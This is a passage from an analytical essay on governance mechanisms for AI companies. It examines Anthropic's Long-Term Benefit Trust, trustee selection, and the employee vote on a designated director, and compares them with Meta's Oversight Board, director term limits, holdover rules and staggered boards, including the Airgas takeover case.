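Anthropic also has a say in who becomes a trustee. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. According to the final prospectus, the existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, with advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Neither procedure gives the company a veto, but its objections may still carry weight, because the trustees depend on it for information and may not want to start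 a new colleague's term with a dispute.

The trust agreement stayed private for three years. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the main filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

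### The trustees since 2023

Nine people have served as voting trustees.

| Trustee | Main position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
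| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of a term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of a term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
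| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

The trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three from April 2024 to June 2025, from January to July 2026, and from August to October 2026. One seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

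Every director the trust is known or thought to have chosen joined the board when only three trustees were in office. Jay Kreps joined in May 2024 and Reed Hastings in May 2025, when the trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan joined in February and April 2026, when the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they choose one another, two people could have decided each appointment. A designer who wants five trustees to weigh in could require at least four to be in office before the trust fills a board seat, but then a slow search for trustees would also delay the appointment of directors.

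All four directors came from business. Liddell, for example, was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic (2026) quotes Shah crediting the trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings, and the company announced that the trust had chosen Narasimhan. For Liddell, there is only an inference by loops that the trust chose him. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October.

The early departures suggest one reason trustees are hard to find. Matheny and Christiano knew a lot about AI policy and safety, and that expertise led to outside roles that were awkward to combine with overseeing an AI developer. Choosing people from other fields avoids some of these conflicts, but those trustees know less about the technology.

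### The designated director and the employee vote

The October 2026 filing disclosed a check on the trust's choice of directors. One of the trust's four board seats is for a "designated" director. If the trust fills that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to Anthropic's employees. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. Zinner, who read the final prospectus, also notes an extra approval requirement for one of the trust's seats.

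The employees vote with Class E stock, which Anthropic created for staff other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic rights and carries a vote on only a few matters. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the stock, so a rival's staff cannot vote on directors.

Suppose the trustees want to give the designated seat to a researcher who thinks Anthropic should develop its models more slowly, and the committee objects. The researcher can join the board if the employees back the trustees, but if they back the committee, the trustees have to find someone else or leave the seat empty.

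The check covers only one seat, but the trust needs that seat for its majority. The trust fills three other seats freely, and the founders elect the remaining three through their shares. If those two groups of directors disagree, the designated director, who holds the checked seat, decides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is right in that they can keep the trust's candidate out of the deciding seat, but they cannot put their own candidate in it, and they need the nominating committee to start the process.

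Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, even though listed companies normally reserve it for independent directors. Nasdaq exempts a *controlled company*, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's voting power therefore allows a senior manager to help decide whether to contest the trust's choice of director. That director would also supervise Amodei's brother, the chief executive.

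Changing who sits on a committee normally takes a majority of the board. While the designated seat is empty, the trust's other three directors are not a majority, so they would need a vote from a director the founders elected. It would be better to fill the committee with independent directors from the start, since the exemption allows managers on the committee but does not require them.

There is a reasonable case for the employee vote itself. OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic seems to have written a similar power into its rules. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation. If the trust wins the vote, managers could hardly say that the staff rejected the new director. The vote covers only one seat, so employees cannot use it to take over the board.

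But the employees answer to the managers on one side of the dispute, and many hold shares whose value could fall if a cautious director joined. A secret ballot would protect them from pressure by their managers but wouldn't remove the financial incentive. The employees would also vote only if the committee objected to the trustees' choice, and it would have no reason to object to a weak director whom management liked.

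### Secrecy, independence and expertise

Until October 2026, critics complained most about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Four days before the company filed the trust agreement, a Wall Street Journal article still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. The article appears in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

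Filing the agreement answered much of this criticism, but it did not explain why the trustees chose particular people. Anthropic's public benefit report, which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust (Anthropic, 2026). That is useful, although a separate report from the trust would look more independent.

The company's influence over the trustees is harder to assess. Anthropic's board picked the founding trustees, and one of them, Shah, still chairs the trust. Fontaine mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, as well as with the trust's team, in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Bernanke's role includes contributing to Anthropic's economic research, which will teach him about the company but also make him a colleague of people he is supposed to help oversee.

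Some of this contact is necessary. A trustee who never met the chief executive could not judge whether the board was supervising him properly, and the company may know about conflicts of interest that the trustees have missed. Consultation becomes a problem if the trustees regularly drop candidates the company dislikes. The public announcements don't show whether this happens, because they name only the people appointed.

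Cuéllar's move is more troubling. When he joined the trust in January 2026, he planned to leave Carnegie for a post at Stanford that summer. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. He had been a trustee for about seven months, during which Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board. Nothing suggests that he favored the company in the hope of a job. But the ban on owning stock cannot prevent the temptation to do so, because a future salary is not a stake in the company until the trustee accepts the offer.

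Mowshowitz instead argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds support this view. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four built a career in it. Their fields are global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, the only alignment researcher to have served as a trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

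Trustees do not need to run safety tests themselves, because their job is to judge people, and Stubbs has experience weighing technical claims on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. But the trust has not chosen a safety researcher as a director, which weakens the case for having none among the trustees. The trustees and their directors must rely largely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous, and the staff work for the managers whom the board supervises. A trustee with a safety background could at least recognize an evasive answer, and could help the others tell a strong board candidate from a merely well-known one.

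Skeptics also doubt that any such body can constrain a company with so much money at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (2026) reports both this view and that of supporters, who think that trustees without a financial stake are a meaningful check and that a name like Bernanke's makes the trust harder to ignore. A famous trustee can attract attention, but ignoring the trust would hurt the company only if that trustee were willing to criticize the company in public or resign in protest. Bahl and Robinson praised Anthropic's leaders when they left. Their praise may have been sincere, but it is little evidence of how the trust would behave in a dispute.

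### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta used a trust to keep its Oversight Board independent. The board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who proposed the Oversight Board, also helped to design and test Anthropic's trust.

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, promised $130 million to a trust that would fund the Oversight Board. Under the board's charter, the company appoints the trustees, and the trustees formally appoint the board's members. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, then chose the other initial members jointly with them. For later vacancies, a committee of sitting members picks candidates, and the company and the public may suggest names. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

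Two bodies have to accept each new member of the Oversight Board, whereas Anthropic's trustees both search for a new trustee and vote on that person. The Oversight Board's charter also clearly protects members who make unpopular decisions. An Anthropic trustee who annoys the other trustees can lose the seat within a year if they don't renew the term.

Meta's way of choosing trustees is weaker because the company appoints them, so it still influences the body that confirms the board's members. Anthropic gave up the equivalent power after choosing the first five trustees, though it kept the right to be told about new ones in advance.

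The two bodies also have very different powers. The Oversight Board can tell Meta to restore a post, but it elects none of Meta's directors. In an amendment to the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta and any other funders "commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts, which is weaker than committing to follow them. Anthropic's trustees advise the company's leaders on critical decisions, and Bilanz reports that they can block important ones, though they do not run the company day to day. Their main power is choosing directors, and it does not depend on the company's intentions, because a validly elected director has a legal right to vote on the board.

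Meta's method is the better model for choosing members, but Anthropic's gives the chosen members more power. A mission body could combine the two methods by having one group propose trustees and another elect them, while excluding the company from both steps.

### Outside nominators, published reasons and an enforcer

Outside nominators would help most with slow appointments and missing expertise. A university, a consumer organization and a group of safety researchers could keep a list of people who had agreed to serve and had already been checked for conflicts of interest. The trustees would choose from the list when a seat opened. With such a list, the trust might not have had only three members for 14 months after Christiano left. Requiring one nominator to propose people with a background in AI safety would keep the trust from losing that expertise by accident.

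Someone would also have to choose the nominators, and a safety group given that role might propose friends or former staff. Letting the trustees reject nominees would reduce that risk. But they should have to ask the nominators for more names rather than substitute their own, or the outside list would soon become a formality.

Publishing reasons would be easier. The trustees could do it immediately, without anyone else's consent. Anthropic already announces new trustees, but with warm quotations from its executives that don't help readers judge the choice. A useful statement would include what gap the trustees wanted to fill, how many candidates they interviewed and whether the company objected to the person chosen. It could omit the names of unsuccessful candidates. A statement would not stop a bad appointment, but it would have settled who chose Liddell, and it would make a long run of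 vacancies harder to leave unexplained.

A cooling-off period would address what happened with Cuéllar. Trustees could agree when they join not to work for Anthropic for, say, two years after leaving. Some good candidates might refuse, but that seems an acceptable loss because the trust is supposed to consist of people who want nothing from the company.

The last remedy is an independent enforcer, a person or organization with the right to take the trustees to court. Jersey, a British Crown dependency with a large trust industry, requires non-charitable purpose trusts to have an enforcer, who cannot be a trustee. Anthropic's trust agreement could name an enforcer in addition to the company and its stockholders. The enforcer would need access to the trustees' records and a budget that the company could not cut.

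Even a well-funded enforcer could not do much about poor judgment. A court is unlikely to rule that Bernanke was the wrong choice or that the trust needed a computer scientist. It could more easily enforce definite duties, such as filling a seat within six months, disclosing a job offer, or leaving the room while the others discuss one's own renewal, but the trust agreement would have to include them. Someone would still have to appoint the enforcer, but a bad choice would do less harm than a bad choice of trustee, because an enforcer can only ask a judge to act and cannot put anyone on the board.

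## Setting terms and term limits

Founders also have to decide how long each appointment, or *term*, lasts. A *term limit* caps the total time one person may serve. If a board has terms but no term limits, its appointers can renew the same people indefinitely, as Anthropic's trustees can renew one another.

### What founders have to decide

Two three-year terms and a single six-year term both allow six years of service, but a director on three-year terms has to be reappointed halfway through. Whoever made the original appointment usually makes that decision. They know the director's work, but they may also want to drop a critic, and declining to renew a director attracts less attention than removing one.

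In Britain, ministers decide whether to reappoint the people who run public bodies. Appointees normally serve no more than two consecutive terms or ten years in one post, according to *Length of tenure* (2026) by the Office of the Commissioner for Public Appointments. A minister can exceed this limit in exceptional circumstances but must tell an independent commissioner before announcing the decision. The commissioner received 41 such notices in 2024–25. A mission body could copy this rule, so that an outsider would hear of every exception before it was announced.

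Many term limits apply only to consecutive terms. BoardSource, an American organization that advises nonprofit boards, defines them this way in *Terms and Term Limits*. Under such a limit, a director can step down, wait and return. If the required break is only a year, a friend can hold the seat until the director comes back, so a board that wants real turnover needs either a lifetime cap or a break as long as a full term.

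Large American companies are more likely to limit directors' age than their years of service. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, 2025) reports that 62.1 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had a retirement age for directors in 2025, down from 67.4 percent in 2021. The usual age is now 75. Few companies cap years of service, and those that do typically choose 12 to 15 years. An age limit would suit an AI developer badly. A limit of 75 would let a friend of the founders who joined at 45 stay for 30 years, but would exclude a 76-year-old retired scientist with no ties to management.

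### Rules in Delaware, California and Britain

Delaware sets no maximum term for nonprofit directors, according to a guide to state laws from Independent Sector (2016), an association of charities and foundations. The founders of a Delaware nonprofit can therefore choose almost any term length.

California is stricter, with section 5220 of its Corporations Code capping directors' terms at four years for charitable nonprofits with members and six years for those without. In both cases the term is one year unless the articles or bylaws set a different one. The longer maximum for nonprofits without members is a little odd, because their directors have no outside voters to face. Section 5220 does not limit the number of terms, so a self-perpetuating board could re-elect the same people every six years for life.

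The section also bars any amendment from extending the term for which a sitting director was elected, and if there are members, they must approve any bylaw that lengthens terms. Different rules apply to directors whom a designator chooses, as at ICANN. They serve for whatever term the bylaws set, and if the bylaws set none, they stay until someone amends or repeals the provision that created their seat. Founders who use designators should therefore write a term into the bylaws.

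California's maximums do not bind the OpenAI Foundation, which is a Delaware corporation. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* sets a five-year maximum.

Britain relies more on voluntary guidance, such as the Good Governance Steering Group's (2025) code for charities in England and Wales. The code recommends fixed terms and no more than nine years of service unless there are exceptional reasons. A charity should carry out a rigorous review before reappointing a trustee after nine years, and explain the decision in its annual report. This lets a charity keep someone it can't easily replace, but the trustees who want to keep a colleague also conduct the review. A controlling board should have an outsider conduct it.

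### When a term ends without a successor

In California, as in Delaware, directors whose terms have ended stay by default until their successors take over. This practice, called *holdover*, prevents a late election from emptying the board. But a director can hold over for years with no fixed term and lose the seat as soon as the appointer picks someone else, which leaves the director poorly placed to challenge the appointer.

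Holdover can defeat a term limit too. If a director reaches a six-year limit and the board cannot agree on a replacement, the director has a good argument for staying unless the rules say otherwise. California lets a nonprofit's articles or bylaws switch off holdover, and section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a nonprofit's charter depart from the usual rules. A charter could end holdover after six months and let an outside panel fill the seat, as in any other deadlock.

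Holdover does not keep a seat filled when a director resigns, as Jay Kreps did at Anthropic. If every director leaves a Delaware company, any officer or stockholder can call a special meeting of stockholders or ask the Court of Chancery to order an election, according to the copy of section 223 published by Counsel Stack. If all the directors of a California nonprofit without members resign, die or become incompetent, a court can appoint new ones.

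### Yearly renewal and single long terms

Short terms let an appointer correct a mistake without proving misconduct, but they make directors depend on whoever votes on renewal. To serve nine years, a director on one-year terms needs eight renewals, one on three-year terms needs two, and one on a single nine-year term needs none.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants another term may agree to a weak choice of director. This can happen without anyone making a threat, and outsiders would see only a unanimous decision.

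Courts and central banks often appoint members for one long, non-renewable term. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for 12 years, and members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve for eight. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights used to serve renewable six-year terms, so a judge who ruled against a government might need that government's nomination to stay. In 2010, Europe's governments replaced these terms with a single nine-year term to make the judges more independent.

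A long term protects a director only if the appointer cannot end it early. The OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time, so giving them nine-year terms would change little. By contrast, only the European Court of Justice can remove a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, and only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job.

Long terms also keep bad directors in place. Being lazy or easily led is not grounds for removal, and nine years is a very long time in AI. Near the end of the term, a director may also start thinking about the next job. A ban on later employment at the company would help, but a director could still hope for work at one of its investors or customers.

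A single term of about six years seems a reasonable compromise for directors overseeing an AI developer. It removes the renewal vote, and the mission body can still replace a disappointing director within a few years.

### How many nonprofits use limits

Surveys agree that limits are common but not how common.

| Survey | Organizations | Share with term limits | Most common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
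| BoardSource, 2016 guide | US nonprofits | 71% | Two three-year terms |
| BoardSource, *Terms and Term Limits* | US nonprofits | 54% | Two three-year terms |
| CAPTRUST, 2025 | US nonprofits | 66% | |
| C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group, 2026 | Foundations | 75% | Three three-year terms |

*Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits*, by the investment adviser CAPTRUST, cites BoardSource's data as evidence that term limits have become more common. BoardSource's two figures make that hard to accept, but they may differ mainly because different people responded. BoardSource's *Survey collection* describes its 2026 survey as a non-random sample of chief executives and board chairs who chose to take part. C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group's figure may be the most relevant to the OpenAI Foundation because it covers foundations, although few foundations control a large company.

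None of these surveys shows that limits make boards better. BoardSource warns that its survey cannot establish cause and effect, because it covers each organization at only one point in time. Well-run nonprofits may be more likely to adopt limits.

BoardSource (2016) recommends term limits, arguing that regular turnover makes a board think about its composition, brings in new contacts and offers a respectful way to part with unproductive members. It makes an exception for family foundations, which may have few qualified and interested candidates. AI developers have a similar problem if they want directors who understand the technology but have no stake in the company or its rivals.

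### Tenure and company performance

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, studied 2,222 large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2010. They calculated the average number of years that each company's outside directors had served, and compared it with the company's *Tobin's Q* a year later. Tobin's Q is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A simplified version of their equation is:

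Q = a + b × T + c × T²

T is average tenure, and a stands for everything else that affects Q, including fixed differences between companies. Huang and Hilary found that b was positive and c was negative, so value rises with tenure and then falls. The peak is at T = −b / (2c), which was about 10 years, or between 8 and 11 depending on the version of the equation.

Raising average tenure from five years to seven increased predicted Q only from 1.697 to 1.720, a little over 1 percent. Huang and Hilary think directors make better decisions as they learn about the company, until they become too close to its managers.

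Companies in trouble might struggle to attract new directors, so poor performance could cause long tenure rather than result from it. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, which change a board's average tenure by chance. Relative to expectations, the share price fell 1.4 percent over three days when a death moved the average away from the best level, and rose 1 percent when a death moved it closer. But a death also removes a particular person, and investors may have been reacting to the loss of that person's skills or influence.

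Huang and Hilary measured how long directors had served so far, not how long they served in total, so the result does not support a ten-year limit. If directors join at regular intervals and all serve equally long, an average of ten years means that each stays for twenty. A nine-year limit would keep the average at 4.5 years or less, well below the peak. The study did not test term limits, but taken at face value it suggests that the limits in charity codes are too short for ordinary companies.

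Two of its other findings have conflicting implications for AI developers. Long tenure generally did more harm at companies with a powerful chief executive, such as a founder or someone who had been in the job a long time, while short tenure did more harm at companies that outside analysts found hard to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a founder as chief executive and are hard for outsiders to assess.

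The study also measured value to investors, and a board that delayed a profitable but dangerous model might lower Tobin's Q while doing what its mission required. Shareholders elected most of these directors, so the study offers little evidence about people who answer to a foundation or trust. Anthropic is too young for any director to have served ten years. The most useful lesson for a mission body is probably the general one that directors need several years to learn the business and can eventually grow too comfortable with its managers.

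### A seven-seat board with a six-year limit

Suppose a mission body has seven directors, each limited to two three-year terms. The board must replace at least seven directors every six years, and more if some leave early. If a third of directors serve only one term, average service falls to five years and the board needs between eight and nine new directors every six years.

The table compares this limit with longer ones. It assumes that everyone serves the maximum, that vacancies are evenly spaced, and that a new director needs 18 months to understand the company.

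| | 6-year limit | 9-year limit | 12-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New directors every six years | 7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Average time served so far | 3 years | 4.5 years | 6 years |
| Directors still learning at any time | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Time for nominators to choose four of the seven | 3.4 years | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |

With a six-year limit, nearly two of the seven directors are still learning at any time. A board with one AI safety researcher would also have to find another every six years, and might have nobody who could judge a safety test during the search. Many charities already struggle to recruit directors. In May 2026, 58 percent of the Canadian charities surveyed for CICP's *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience* had an open board seat, and 43 percent found it difficult or very difficult to recruit qualified people. An AI developer can offer directors more money and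 prestige than most charities, but it has to rule out many experts because they work for, invest in or advise its competitors.

A shorter limit also gives more power to whoever proposes candidates. With a six-year limit, nominators who start today will have chosen a majority of the board in about three and a half years, half the time they would need with a 12-year limit. This helps if the board has become too friendly with management and the nominators are independent. But if the chief executive suggests most of the names, frequent vacancies let management reshape the board faster. A chief executive who stays for 12 years would also outlast two complete boards and know far more about the company's past decisions than any director.

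Term limits for directors should therefore come with term limits for the people who nominate them. Otherwise a trustee or committee chair who never has to leave could choose one generation of directors after another. Departing directors could also work alongside their successors for a few months, with only one of them voting, so that the board keeps some of the expertise it would otherwise lose.

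## Deciding whether to stagger the terms

Seven directors with three-year terms can all come up for election in the same year, or a few can come up each year. If a few come up each year, the board is *staggered* or, in legal language, *classified*. The US Senate works this way, with about a third of its seats up for election every two years, so one election never replaces most senators.

Companies mostly stagger their boards to resist hostile takeovers. But staggered terms that keep a hostile buyer out can also stop a mission body from replacing directors it regrets choosing.

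### Three groups and two elections

Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code lets a company split its directors into as many as three groups, which the statute calls "classes" though they are unrelated to classes of stock. The first group's terms end at the first annual meeting after the split, the second group's a year later, and the third group's a year after that. Directors elected at that first meeting or later serve three years. A company can make the split in its charter, its first bylaws or a later bylaw that shareholders adopt, so directors who fear losing an election usually can't stagger the board on their own.

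Staggering would achieve little if shareholders could still dismiss all the directors at once. Section 141(k) therefore makes an exception to the usual rule that shareholders can remove directors without cause. They can remove the directors of a classified board only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. An outsider who wants to replace the directors but can't prove wrongdoing has to wait for their terms to end.

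With seven seats, the groups have two, two and three directors. The table shows how many seats an outsider would hold after winning every vote.

| Order of the groups | After one election | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 2, 3, 2 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

On a seven-seat board split into three groups, an outsider must win two annual elections to gain a majority. This takes a little over a year if the outsider appears just before an annual meeting, and almost two years if they appear just after one. If the whole board were elected annually, it would take a year at most. Two groups would protect the board less reliably than three, because one group would have four of the seven seats and an outsider could win control in a single election.

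Staggering also makes it harder for a minority of shareholders to elect anyone. Under cumulative voting, a group can be sure of a seat if it has more than 1 / (n + 1) of the votes, where n is the number of open seats. The threshold is 12.5 percent when all seven seats are open, 25 percent when three are, and a third when two are.

### Ways around a staggered board

Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, call a staggered board "effective" only if it forces a challenger to win two elections. Many boards with staggered terms don't meet this test.

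Some companies set staggered terms in their bylaws, which shareholders can usually amend. A challenger with enough support can repeal the staggered terms and then replace the whole board. Other companies have charters that allow shareholders to remove directors without cause, so staggered terms give directors almost no protection from removal.

A challenger can also try to add seats. Suppose the outsider in the table has won two of seven seats, and shareholders can enlarge the board and fill the new places. Adding four seats would give the outsider six of eleven. The charter can prevent this by fixing the board's size or by letting only the directors enlarge the board and fill the new seats. A mission body should choose a fixed size, because the other method would let directors fill seats that the mission body expects to fill itself.

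The last method is to bring the next election forward. Directors' terms end at annual meetings, so a challenger who has just won one election may try to hold the next "annual" meeting a few months later. Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried this in 2010 during its bid for a rival, Airgas.

### Airgas

Airgas had nine directors in three groups of three. It also had a *poison pill*, a plan that would let the other shareholders buy stock at a discount if anyone acquired 15 percent of the company, which made a hostile purchase ruinously expensive. Only the board could cancel the plan, so Air Products had to change the board before it could buy the shares.

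Air Products made a public offer for Airgas of $60 a share in February 2010 and later raised it. At the annual meeting in September, Airgas shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates. They also approved a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January 2011, when Air Products could have won three more seats and a majority. Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down in November. It read Airgas's charter as giving directors terms of about three years. The bylaw would have cut some of those terms short by roughly eight months, which amounted to removing directors without the 67 percent vote that Airgas's rules required.

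In December Air Products made a final offer of $70. The three directors it had nominated studied the company's plans, took advice and agreed with the rest of the board that Airgas was worth more. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery allowed the board to keep the pill, although the judge, William Chandler, wrote that he personally thought it had already served its purpose. Air Products could have tried to win more seats later that year, but it withdrew.

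The gap between elections decided the outcome. Shareholders had backed Air Products' candidates, but they couldn't complete the change of control for many more months, and keeping a large bid open that long is expensive and uncertain. The delay turned out well for those who kept their shares, because in November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share. The American stock market had risen by a little over half in the meantime, which explains much, but not all, of the increase over Air Products' bid.

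Air Products had picked the three new directors and paid for their campaign, but within a few months they opposed its offer, because they owed their duties to Airgas and had learned things that Air Products did not know. Similarly, if a mission body such as a foundation or trust appoints two or three people to a staggered board, they may come to agree with the other directors before it can appoint any more.

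### Whether staggering helps or harms companies

Researchers broadly agree that an effective staggered board makes a hostile takeover much harder. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian examined about 90 hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and found none in which the bidder won control of an effective staggered board through elections. With such a board, an average target's chance of staying independent was 61 percent rather than 34 percent, and the first bidder's chance of success was 14 percent rather than 34 percent.

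They also estimated that these boards reduced returns to the targets' shareholders by 8 to 10 percent over the nine months after a bid. Shareholders of companies that stayed independent generally did worse than if the bid had succeeded, and companies that were sold did not get high enough prices to make up the difference. Nine months is a short time, though, and by that measure Airgas's refusal would have looked like a mistake.

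It is harder to tell how staggering affects the great majority of companies, which never receive a hostile bid. Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values relative to their assets. But a company whose shares are cheap has more reason to fear a takeover, so the low value might have led the company to stagger its board, rather than the other way around.

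*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies from 1978 to 2015 to see how their value changed when they adopted or dropped a staggered board. It found no evidence that staggering lowered value on average. Value rose with staggering at companies that did a lot of research or depended heavily on relationships with employees, customers and suppliers. The paper's explanation is that these people invest more in a company if a new owner can't suddenly change its plans. Following the same company over time removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, but a board may still change its structure just as the company's prospects are changing, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

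The Airgas case allowed a test of how staggered boards affect share prices, because staggered boards in Delaware were weaker than before for about six weeks in the fall of 2010, between the two courts' rulings on the January meeting. *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) compared the share prices of companies that the rulings should have affected most with those of other companies, and found that prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards reduced value. *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?* (Amihud and Stoyanov, 2017) found that this result lost statistical significance after modest changes to the sample, such as leaving out some very small companies. Cohen and Wang defended the result with further tests. Even if they are right, share prices over a few weeks reflect investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

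*Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) studied nearly 3,000 companies from 1990 to 2013 and found that staggered boards had no significant average effect on company value once the analysis accounted more fully for differences between companies. Staggering seemed to help some companies and hurt others, so the article advised against both requiring and banning it.

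More recent work has tried to identify which companies benefit. In 1990, after the British conglomerate BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer, the state imposed staggered boards on public companies incorporated there but let them opt out. Because the companies had not chosen the change, its effects are a better test than most. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) found that company values, research spending and patents rose after the law, mainly at innovative companies. *The Life Cycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2022) covered takeover defenses more generally and found that they were associated with higher value at young companies and lower value at older ones, partly because companies rarely remove defenses that have stopped being useful.

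These findings mildly favor a staggered board at an AI developer, at least in its early years, because such a company spends heavily on research and is hard for outsiders to value. But nearly all of the research concerns directors who answer to shareholders, and it measures only benefits to shareholders. For a mission body, the most useful figure may be the rise from 34 to 61 percent in the chance of staying independent. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian treat that rise mostly as a drawback, but if the likely buyer would abandon the mission, it is the main reason to stagger the terms.

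Large companies have moved away from staggering. A Harvard program that Bebchuk directed helped investors press for annual elections, and about 100 large American companies agreed to them between 2011 and 2014. KSL notes that annual elections make companies more responsive to shareholders on issues like executive pay and strategy.

### When the appointer is a mission body

Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to change the board quickly, including a well-meaning foundation or trust. Suppose a trust elects four of seven directors and learns that all four have been approving whatever management proposes. If it can remove them at will, it can replace them the same day. If the board is staggered and directors can be removed only for cause, the trust has to wait for their terms to expire, because deferring to management is not misconduct.

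The trust could have to wait longer than a hostile buyer to change the board's majority. If the trust's four seats are split one, one and two across the three groups, it needs all three annual elections to replace all four directors, which would take more than two years. It needs all four for a majority. An outsider able to win every seat would need only two elections. Putting two of the trust's seats in one group, two in another and the other three directors in the last would shorten the trust's wait to two elections.

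A delay in replacing directors can be useful if the wrong people control the mission body. Someone who gained control of three trustees could otherwise replace most of a company's directors at once. With staggered terms and removal only for cause, the sitting directors would have a year or more to object publicly or go to court. But an honest trust faces the same delay, and the trust is more likely to need to correct an ordinary bad appointment than to be taken over. It seems better to directly protect how trustees are chosen and let the trust act quickly.

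Delaware law allows directors elected by one class of stock to have their own term lengths, so a charter could stagger the seats that ordinary shareholders fill and leave the mission body's seats out of the three groups. It could also give the mission body's directors single six-year terms, which the ordinary three-group arrangement can't provide.

The charter should then say that the mission body may remove its directors with or without cause. Section 141(k) applies the for-cause rule to a company "whose board is classified", so if the charter is silent, a director could argue that the rule covers the whole board, including seats outside the staggered groups. Likewise, if OpenAI Group ever staggered its board, the Foundation's power to replace directors at any time would depend on charter language preserving it.

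### Anthropic after the founders

KSL reports that Anthropic has arranged for its board to become staggered when the founders' Class F share disappears, which happens if too few founders remain in the company that holds it. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms.

The timing makes sense because staggering would add little while the Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. During that time, no outsider can win a contested seat unless the founders are divided. Once the share is gone, anyone can try to win seats by buying stock. Facebook made a similar arrangement when it went public in 2012. Its board would become staggered, and its directors removable only for cause, once the special shares owned by Mark Zuckerberg and other early holders no longer had a majority of the votes.

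A buyer might find plenty of stock for sale. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the offering, not counting extra shares the underwriters could buy. Their shares have no vote on general matters, but Lichtenberg explains that they become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. More than a quarter of the company's stock could therefore gain votes through such sales.

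It is less clear which seats the three groups will include. KSL describes the whole board as dividing, which would split seven seats into groups of two, two and three. But the description would also fit staggering only the three seats that shareholders elect, with one in each group, and Delaware law permits either arrangement.

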